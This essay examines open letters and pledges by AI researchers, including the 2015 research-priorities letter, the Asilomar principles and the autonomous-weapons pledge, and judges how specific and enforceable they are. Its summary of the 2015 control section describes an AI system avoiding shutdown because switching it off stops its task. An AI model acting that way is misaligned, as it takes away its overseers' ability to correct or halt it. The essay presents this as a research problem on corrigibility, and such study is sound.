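# Open letters by AI researchers calling for beneficial and safe AI: content, signatories and limits

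## What an open letter is and how to read one

An open letter is a public text in which named people ask others to act. Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of open letters about how AI should develop. Company founders, scientists from other fields and members of the public have also signed them. The letters range in length from a single sentence to a few pages. Their signatories have asked for anything from more research on safety to a ban on building certain systems.

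Most of these texts use a few terms without defining them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier company builds such models. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) expresses this aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

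The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has organised many of the best-known letters. It is a non-profit founded in 2014, with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Critics accuse it of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate problems, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI's outlook matters to readers of the letters because the organiser helps write the text, chooses whom to approach first and keeps the list of signatories.

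### Kinds of text

Titles are a poor guide to what these texts are. It is more useful to sort them by whom the signatories address and whom the text binds. None of these texts has the force of law, so "binds" means only that somebody has promised something about their own conduct.

In an ordinary open letter, the signatories address somebody else and bind nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has gathered 31,810 signatures, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. People who weren't training AI systems, such as a physicist or a retired schoolteacher, could also sign it.

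A statement is a short open letter, often one sentence long, whose signatories assert a view or a priority. It may be addressed only to the public. Principles are a list of aims that signatories endorse without settling who must carry them out or committing to act themselves. The standard example in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 5,720 signatures.

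Pledges are different because the signatories bind themselves. For example, an engineer might promise never to work on a certain kind of weapon, and colleagues can later hold her to it. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, usually to a government, that no law enforces. It binds the company about as firmly as a pledge binds an engineer, though the government can ask the company about its progress.

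Texts often fit more than one of these kinds. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a statement by title and length, but its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Because they are asking others to act, the statement needs the same reading as a longer letter.

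### From draft to list of names

A small group writes the text of an open letter before anyone else sees it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2023 pause letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. FLI says that all the other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it. More people can contribute to a set of principles. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how FLI, for its 2017 conference, reviewed reports on AI, compiled a long list of differing views on how to manage it, and tried to distil the list into principles.

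Signatories then bargain over the wording. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, which draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's archive, Russell tried to make his 1955 manifesto against nuclear war acceptable to both sides of the Cold War. Two of the eleven signatories still wanted changes, which the text in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) records in three footnotes. Where the manifesto asks whether mankind will renounce war, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added "as a means of settling differences between States", which seems to exclude revolutions and civil wars. The geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a reduction of armaments only if it meant a balanced reduction of all armaments.

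A modern letter can have thirty thousand signatories, too many to footnote each one's reservations, so drafters have to allow for disagreement in the wording. They can soften a demand until people who disagree with one another can all sign it. They can also sharpen it, since a well-known scientist may not want to put her name to a truism.

Once the organisers have a first group of prominent signatories, they send the text to journalists under embargo, meaning the press agrees to hold the story until a set time. The web form for everyone else opens around the launch. In 2023 the embargoed letter leaked early, and people added false names to the list before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready. The list keeps growing while the form stays open, so any count of signatures needs a date. The AI Safety Newsletter gave the Statement on Superintelligence over 50,000 signatories when it reported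 the launch, and FLI has since listed 134,015.

Somebody also has to check which signatures are real. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that every signature it publishes goes through an e-mail check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It uses the label "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has stated on a public web page that they signed.

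The e-mail check works much like a password reset. The Leiden Declaration, another text that collects signatures online, describes the steps on its *Verify by Email* page. The site sends a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. The signer clicks it, then enters a name and, optionally, an affiliation and a comment. For an institutional address, the site can suggest the affiliation from its records of academic domains, and it displays a badge beside the name.

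These checks catch different kinds of fraud. Clicking an emailed link proves that someone controls the mailbox, which is good evidence of identity for a university address but weak evidence for a free webmail account. Contacting a famous professor directly shows whether they were the person who signed. None of these checks can establish how closely signatories read the letter or how much of it they believe.

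### Two precedents

Scientists were signing public warnings about technology long before they signed any about AI. In December 1954 Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. He then began asking a few eminent scientists of different nationalities and politics to sign a joint declaration. Albert Einstein agreed in a letter of 11 April 1955, one of the last acts of his life. Nine of the eleven eventual signatories had won Nobel Prizes, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. Russell presented the declaration to the press in London on 9 July.

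The signatories asked scientists to meet and appraise the danger. They also made a much larger request, proposing a resolution that urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They set no deadline and named nobody to check compliance. They argued that a peacetime agreement not to use hydrogen bombs would collapse once war began, because each side would immediately start building the bombs for fear that the other would. They welcomed such an agreement only as a first step.

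The smaller request was met two years later, when 22 participants, including seven Americans and three Soviets, gathered at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings became a permanent series. McMaster University credits them with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto. Governments did not renounce war. If the manifesto influenced them, it did so mainly through the unofficial meetings that followed.

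The recombinant DNA moratorium is closer to what AI researchers have asked for, and FLI itself pointed to it in 2023 as proof that a pause can work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and to copy the result inside bacteria. Their usual bacterium was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut, so a dangerous splice might spread. In July 1974 eleven scientists under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four requests:

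1. Scientists everywhere should join the authors in putting off two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and those that would link the DNA of animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself.
2. Researchers should weigh carefully any plan to join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
3. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, should consider setting up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines.
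4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in the following year.

The authors conceded that they were judging potential risk from few experimental data. They were also giving up experiments of their own, so the text is a pledge as well as an open letter.

Scientists protested against the moratorium but then complied, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk. Their requirements ranged from white coats and a ban on eating for the lowest-risk experiments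 to airlocks, showers and incinerated exhaust air for the highest-risk ones. They recommended that a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins, still be deferred.

Federal funding made these rules enforceable. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (1976) issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and took effect that day for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines were not law, as Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, but other federal agencies adopted them too, and an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its funds. Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Johnson wrote that most of industry complied voluntarily,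 whereas the National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then in the field to comply. As experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, NIH loosened the rules, and in 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

The 1974 scientists' moratorium succeeded, but under conditions that AI letters lack. Its signatories worked in the field they asked to stop, and one agency funded the vast majority of the research. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute described its call as addressing "a very small pool of actors", so nearly all of its thousands of signatories were making a request of other people. Frontier companies also don't depend on research grants that an agency could withhold.

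### Seven questions

Readers can ask seven questions of any of these texts. Who is it addressed to? What do the signatories want done? When should it be done by? How could anyone test whether it had succeeded? Who checks? What happens if there is a breach? Who is meant to benefit?

Take an invented sentence of a familiar sort: "AI should be developed responsibly." Its grammar already gives trouble, since the verb has no agent and so nobody in particular has to do the developing. A sharper version of the same wish might read:

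> We ask the government to require, from 1 January 2028, that every new frontier model pass a test before release. A model would pass if volunteers without laboratory training did no better at planning a biological attack with it than with an ordinary search engine. A public agency should run the test and publish the result. A company that releases a model without passing should withdraw it and pay 5 per cent of its yearly revenue. The purpose is to protect people and farmed and wild animals from engineered disease.

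| Question | "AI should be developed responsibly" | The rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the addressee? | Nobody in particular | The government and, through it, frontier companies |
| What act? | None; "responsibly" only describes a manner | A legal requirement to pass a test before release |
| By when? | No date | 1 January 2028 |
| How to test success? | No measure, so any developer can claim it | Volunteers' results with the model against results with a search engine |
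| Who checks? | Each developer judges itself | A public agency |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Withdrawal of the model and a fine |
| Who is meant to benefit? | Left open | People, and farmed and wild animals |

The vague sentence is useful because people who disagree can sign it together. If the head of a frontier company and that company's harshest critic both signed, the public would see that the subject is respectable. Every clause of the rewrite would put off some signatories. Some would think the fine too high, others would distrust the agency, and a biologist might object, perhaps rightly, that planning an attack on paper is a bad proxy for carrying one out. A precise demand can be wrong in more ways than a vague one, and it would be unfair to expect answers to all seven questions from a one-sentence statement that only asserts a priority.

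Berg's committee did well by this measure in 1974. It named its addressees, defined the forbidden experiments in terms a biologist could apply to her own work, and tied the end of the deferral to an evaluation of the hazards. It did not say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. NIH filled those two gaps in 1976 and after, with local biosafety committees and the threat of lost funding. The two precedents differ on the last question. Russell and his co-signatories spoke as "members of the species Man" and considered only human survival. The organisers of Asilomar wanted to keep the risks low for laboratory workers, the public and "the animal and plant species sharing our ecosystems".

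## The 2015 research letter and the 2017 Asilomar principles

The AI letters began with a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and ethicists over a long weekend in January 2015. No journalists attended, and participants could not repeat one another's remarks without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Half-day sessions covered the economic effects of AI, law and ethics, and how and when anyone might create human-level AI. A fourth session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", considered whether an AI system might improve itself repeatedly and soon surpass people. Elon Musk spoke at that session, and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, sat on the panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence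 Research Institute (MIRI) studied how to keep such a system safe.

The letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", circulated at the conference, as one participant noted in a post for the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford. It came with a longer document of the same title. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted that document with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They evidently started before the conference, since the bibliography of FLI's January 2015 version includes a web page they consulted on 27 November 2014, and then took comments from attendees. *The future of artificial intelligence*, from CRASSH, a research centre in Cambridge, is therefore only partly right to present the priorities as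 a result of the conference.

### A request for research

The letter is four paragraphs long. The signatories first say that AI research has spent twenty years building intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive an environment and act in it. They then argue that AI has started to become profitable. Once a small improvement is worth a lot of money, companies invest more in research, which leads to further improvements. The signatories expect huge benefits and think AI could conceivably help end disease and poverty. They make one request, for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They close by saying that this research is important and timely, and that it can start at once.

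The 2015 letter does not call for anyone to stop or slow down, and it names no funder, sum or date. It mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any, so someone who read only the letter would not learn whether the signatories feared unemployment, autonomous weapons or machines that escape human control. The attachment covers all three.

The signatories describe their aim in the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it is unclear who "we" are. Elsewhere in the letter, the "we" who recommend research are the signatories, and the "we" who cannot predict what they might achieve with AI are humanity as a whole. "Our AI systems" might belong to either group, or to the companies that build them. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, for example, the bank wants profit, the applicant wants the money, and the regulator wants equal treatment for applicants of every race.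 A system that reliably does what the bank wants may fail the applicant and the regulator.

The word "beneficial" ought to settle such conflicts. The attachment calls for AI that is "beneficial to society" and robust "in the sense that the benefits are ...". So "beneficial" describes the outcomes a system brings about, and "robust" describes how dependably it does so. A surveillance system that always finds a dictator's opponents is robust and does exactly what its owners want. Only "beneficial" rules it out, and neither the letter nor the attachment defines the word. "Society" presumably means human society, since neither text mentions animals.

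Later researchers treated the question of who "we" are as a problem in its own right. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities. It interprets the law and ethics part of the 2015 document as being about how multiple stakeholders who want different things can delegate a task to an AI system.

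### The attached document

The Future of Life Institute's drafters begin with economics. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and whether automation will concentrate income among fewer people. They also ask how people might live well without work, noting that aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of Qatar today have not needed jobs. GDP per capita, they add, may be a poor measure of an automated economy.

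"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also raises legal and ethical questions. According to the paper, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Other questions are how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain and expensive damage to property, whether autonomy can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban could be enforced. The paper's standards for judging AI policies include whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether the policy can be enforced, and whether people will adopt it.

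The technical part has four headings, most of them with a plain question attached. For *verification* the question is "Did I build the system right?" An engineer tries to prove that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The paper's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages everything else on a computer). Its makers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify because a kernel runs on a machine that its designers know completely, whereas a robot works in surroundings that they know only in part, and a system that learns keeps changing after they have finished. A system that rewrites itself is harder still, because it would need to prove its successor safe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal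 system cannot be used in any straightforward way to prove the reliability of another system that reasons as it does.

*Validity* concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" A system can be proved to meet its requirements and still be the wrong one, because the assumptions φ may be false in the real world or the requirements ψ may be a bad description of what people want. The drafters borrow an example from Russell's textbook, in which someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, which it would have had no reason to do if the owner had asked for a clean floor.

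It is easy to correct the goal given to a vacuum cleaner, but the drafters doubt that anyone could write down everything people care about for a powerful system that acts in many areas of life. They compare the task to turning a body of law into a formula that scores outcomes. Even a literal translation is not feasible, and it would work poorly anyway because legislators assume that people will apply the law flexibly. The drafters suggest that a system might instead infer a person's preferences by watching their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

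*Security* means keeping outsiders from manipulating a system. The drafters mention Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and an American military research programme to build hardware and software that would prevent many such flaws. In the long run they also want "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave, so that engineers can defend against attacks from inside as well as outside.

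The last heading, *control*, covers the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The near-term example is a self-driving car returning control to a human driver. The long-term version has become one of the central problems in AI safety. A system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the task, because it cannot finish once it is switched off. The drafters call a system without this tendency corrigible, and they think researchers could make progress on designing one.

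The drafters justify paying for research on machines that may never exist by comparing it to home insurance. People buy insurance without believing that their house will burn down, because a small chance is enough to justify a modest premium. The drafters add that experts have been badly wrong about what is impossible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the version that the Future of Life Institute's drafters published in *AI Magazine* notes that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The argument is sound, but it supports only modest spending, and only if research done in 2015 could help with machines whose design nobody yet knew. Unlike an insurance policy, which pays out when the house burns, the research might turn out to be useless.

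The *AI Magazine* version ends more sharply than the January one. In January the drafters ended by hoping for AI "aligned with human interests". By the end of the year, people had called their agenda "anti-AI". The drafters wrote that they "vigorously contest" this description, and they now called ensuring a beneficial future "the duty of AI researchers".

### Seven million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research grants to be administered by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), most of it for technical work, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the organisers say Musk decided to fund the research after the letter showed him how widely researchers agreed. Musk said the same at the time. But he had also spoken at the conference and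 signed the letter, so he probably needed little persuading.

Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought this would leave good proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000. FLI then announced about $7 million for 37 teams, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. Applicants had asked for roughly 14 to 15 times the amount awarded.

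Many of the projects follow the attachment closely. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, proposed algorithms that notice when the designers' assumption φ about the world is false and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans wanted systems to learn people's preferences even when those people procrastinate and plan badly, because existing methods assumed that everyone chooses optimally. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and Peter Asaro studied who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. FLI also set aside $1.5 million for a strategy centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

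Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives FLI's own count of what the grants produced, which was 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in. It also describes what may be the letter's clearest effect on public funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

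In the same update, Open Philanthropy said it had grown more worried that some researchers would describe a project as safety research and then do the work they would have done anyway. A loosely worded aim makes this easy, since almost any improvement to an AI system makes it do more of what somebody wants. Open Philanthropy had also noticed that deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. It suspected that pressure to keep budgets low had driven away some strong applicants.

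Open Philanthropy was judging a programme it had helped to fund. Dewey, who had co-drafted the priorities and helped run the grants, had since joined its staff, and FLI reviewed the update before publication. The update's criticisms are therefore more persuasive than its praise. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made safety research look more legitimate but was unsure by how much.

### The signatures

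The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatories and described them as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. When *AI Magazine* printed the Future of Life Institute's letter in its Winter 2015 issue, the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including teachers, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. In 2026 the counter on the institute's page shows 11,251, but the text below it still gives "over 8,000". The page lists the publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter's launch.

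The early signatories are more notable than the total number. *AI Magazine* listed the first signatories in the order they signed. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind is sixth, and Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, are eleventh to thirteenth. FLI names none of these three pioneers in the conference photograph. Musk and Yudkowsky also signed. Within ten years, these six signatories were publicly disagreeing about whether advanced AI might wipe out humanity and whether anyone should stop building it.

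They could all sign in 2015 because the letter did not commit them to a view on when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. People who thought an intelligence explosion was likely could support its call for research on corrigible machines, and those who thought it a fantasy could still support work on safer self-driving cars. The attachment covers both views, citing several papers from Yudkowsky's institute and quoting a 2008–09 AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how complex systems behave.

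Signing also did not require any company to delay a product or any professor to drop a project. Some signatories stood to gain, because AI researchers benefit from calls for more AI research and companies that sell AI systems want those systems to work properly. This does not make the signatures insincere, but it means the list is good evidence only that the signatories considered safety a respectable research topic.

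### Twenty-three principles

Two years later, in January 2017, FLI held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls it a sequel to Puerto Rico. This time FLI wanted participants to endorse statements about how people should develop and use AI, as well as how they should study it.

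According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff surveyed attendees about a draft list of principles before the conference and revised it heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and submitted comments, some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

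A 90 per cent threshold lets any 11 people in a room of 100 veto a sentence. It ensures broad support for the sentences that survive, but it also favours wording that few people object to. That support came from people FLI chose to invite, who may not have been typical of the field. FLI's account doesn't list the versions that failed, which would have shown where the participants disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute arranges the principles in three groups. The five under "Research Issues" cover the aims, funding and culture of the field. "Ethics and Values" has thirteen, on such matters as safety, privacy, human control and weapons. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", concern AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017. Three subjects come up again in later letters:

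- **Racing.** "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A separate principle holds that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided".
- **Shared benefit.** "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The principle after it asks that the prosperity AI creates "be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".
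- **Superintelligence.** Developers should build it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The principle on superintelligence sets conditions for building it but does not address whether anyone should build it, the question FLI put to the public in 2025.

Two signatories interpreted the same principle very differently in comments that FLI published. The principle is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts disagree. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can and to prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but disliked what he thought it implied, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He called that worry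 a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the principles' endorsers, and puts the total at more than 3,800 AI researchers and experts. A California resolution, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives the figures as 1,797 AI researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. The institute has displayed the same total since, so the list seems to have stopped growing, though people are still invited to sign.

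### California agrees

The California legislature officially endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state Assembly, led a resolution that passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), a page on a bill-tracking site. Nobody in either chamber voted against it. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the text of the resolution, expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and related public policy.

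In 2023, legislators tried to adopt a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 and it went to a Senate committee, as Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the resolution's author concedes that the principles are "not legally binding". The committee recorded no registered support or opposition from companies, campaign groups or anyone else.

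The same analysis lists bills from that year that would have required action. One would have created a state office to guide how agencies use automated systems, and another would have regulated automated decision tools. Both had stalled in appropriations committees. Those committees hold back bills because of their cost to the state, so the comparison doesn't prove that legislators feared the substance. It does show how little legislators risk by voting unanimously for principles.

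### Could anyone break them?

Several of the Asilomar principles are worded so loosely that it would be hard to show a company had broken them. Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from six months to one because a rival is about to launch. The principle on racing doesn't specify any safety standards, so the company can reply that one month meets its own. If someone objects that it is failing to cooperate, it can point to an industry working group that its engineers attend. The principle on shared benefit is just as loose, because a company that charges for its best model can claim to be reaching as many people as possible, given what the model costs to run. The requirement that superintelligence serve widely shared ideals also rules out little, since few developers would admit that theirs didn't.

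Other principles are more specific. One requires any AI system involved in a judicial decision to give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A court that relied on a secret scoring formula would breach it. Another says people should have the right to access and control the data they generate, which anyone can test by asking a company for their data. The charge of vagueness is therefore fair to only some of the principles, mainly those on racing, shared benefit and superintelligence, where a precise rule would have restricted the leading AI companies the most.

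The defence is that a new field needed a shared agenda before it could have rules. This is convincing for the 2015 letter. Open Philanthropy described the grants that followed as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. The letter was meant to make the subject respectable, so it needed famous names more than exact terms, which were in the attachment. The attachment's section on control gave computer scientists specific problems to work on, such as finding a decision rule that gives a machine no reason to resist shutdown. The letter's signatories also made no promises that they could later break.

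The defence is weaker for the Asilomar principles. By 2017 the research agenda was two years old, and the new text covered conduct as well as research. The 2015 drafters had already named the standards that an AI policy should meet. By those standards, the principle on racing does very well on adoption but fails on verification and enforcement.

The attachment also helps to separate two sources of vagueness, ignorance and the need for broad agreement. Its drafters admitted that "beneficial" had no formal definition, and on sharing wealth they had only questions, such as whether a basic income would work and what should replace GDP. Nobody at Asilomar could have written a precise rule for sharing the gains from AI, because nobody knew what it should contain. The participants could, however, have proposed a precise rule on racing, such as requiring every team to let a competitor's engineers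 test a new system before release and then publish what they found. But a rule that strict would probably have missed the 90 per cent threshold, because some of the people voting ran the teams it would have bound. Whether loose principles change what developers do anyway is a question for research on company conduct.

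## The letters and the pledge against autonomous weapons

The Asilomar participants agreed only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". AI researchers had already called for a ban in 2015, and in 2018 many of them promised never to work on such weapons. Governments were discussing the same weapons in Geneva throughout, so it is fairly easy to trace what happened to the researchers' request.

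### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without anyone approving the strike. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. Systems that only shoot down other weapons don't count either, because "lethal" implies killing a human, according to Conn (2018) in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

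Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target and attacks when the two match. The person who launched it may therefore not know whom it will hit, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The stored description need not involve AI.

Campaigners say such weapons lack "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013. No treaty defines the phrase, but on a reasonable reading, a person has meaningful control if she knows enough about the weapon and its surroundings to foresee what an attack will do, has time to decide, and can call the attack off.

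A weapon can fail this test even if a human approves every strike. An officer might have ten seconds to accept or reject each target that a computer proposes. She makes the final decision, so the weapon is not autonomous by the 2015 definition, but she can hardly check anything. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or about one every 90 seconds. Many officers can share that work, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but it shows that merely requiring human approval might achieve little.

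### Two requests and a promise

| | 2015 letter | 2017 letter | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | AI and robotics researchers, then anyone | Founders of AI and robotics companies | Individuals and organisations |
| Whom they address | Nobody by name | States in the UN weapons talks | Governments, other companies and themselves |
| What they ask for | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A way to prevent an arms race and protect civilians | Strong international norms, regulations and laws |
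| What they promise | Nothing | Nothing, though they offer technical advice | To take no part in such weapons and give them no support |
| Signatures on FLI's page | 34,378 | 110 | 5,218 |

The 2015 letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced it on 28 July at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires. By the next day, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015).

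The signatories acknowledged that autonomous weapons might spare soldiers' lives but might also make leaders readier to go to war. They thought the "key question", however, was whether to start an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so once one major power develops them, others will mass-produce them cheaply. The weapons will then reach the black market and the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories expected these weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also did not want other people to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI in general.

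They left "offensive" undefined, which is a serious gap in a request for a ban, since most governments describe their own weapons as defensive.

The 2017 letter had a narrower purpose. States had set up a group of experts to discuss autonomous weapons, but its first meeting was cancelled because a few governments had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), company founders urged the states to redouble their efforts. The signatories included Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries at the launch. The institute's page now shows 110, perhaps because some co-founders share an entry.

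The founders asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but never used the word "ban". Their request could mean a ban, safety rules or a code of conduct. FLI nevertheless announced the letter under the headline *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017). Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than its press release, but IEEE Spectrum also reported that the founders wanted a ban. Some of them surely did, but their signatures alone don't prove it, and a diplomat who relied on the headlines would have overestimated what the industry had agreed to.

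The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their companies' technology for weapons. They did not promise to take steps in their own firms to prevent this, such as refusing certain customers.

Signatories made such a promise only in 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. They again call for international law and, since none exists yet, promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, production, sale or use of these weapons. According to Conn, over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July.

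Some signatories give up much more than others by making this promise. A robotics engineer who signs gives up possible jobs, and a drone company gives up possible customers. The Sisters of St. Francis and the International Institute of Scientific Meditation also signed, but they presumably had no plans to build weapons. A few signatories went beyond the pledge's text. In *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the company Lucid says it will not allow anyone to use its AI for weaponry of any kind.

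The pledge also does not define "support". An engineer who writes the attack software for an autonomous drone clearly breaks her promise. A company that sells a general-purpose language model to a defence ministry is harder to judge if the ministry's staff then use the model to debug the same software. Nobody is responsible for deciding such cases, and the pledge specifies no penalty.

### How campaigners used the names

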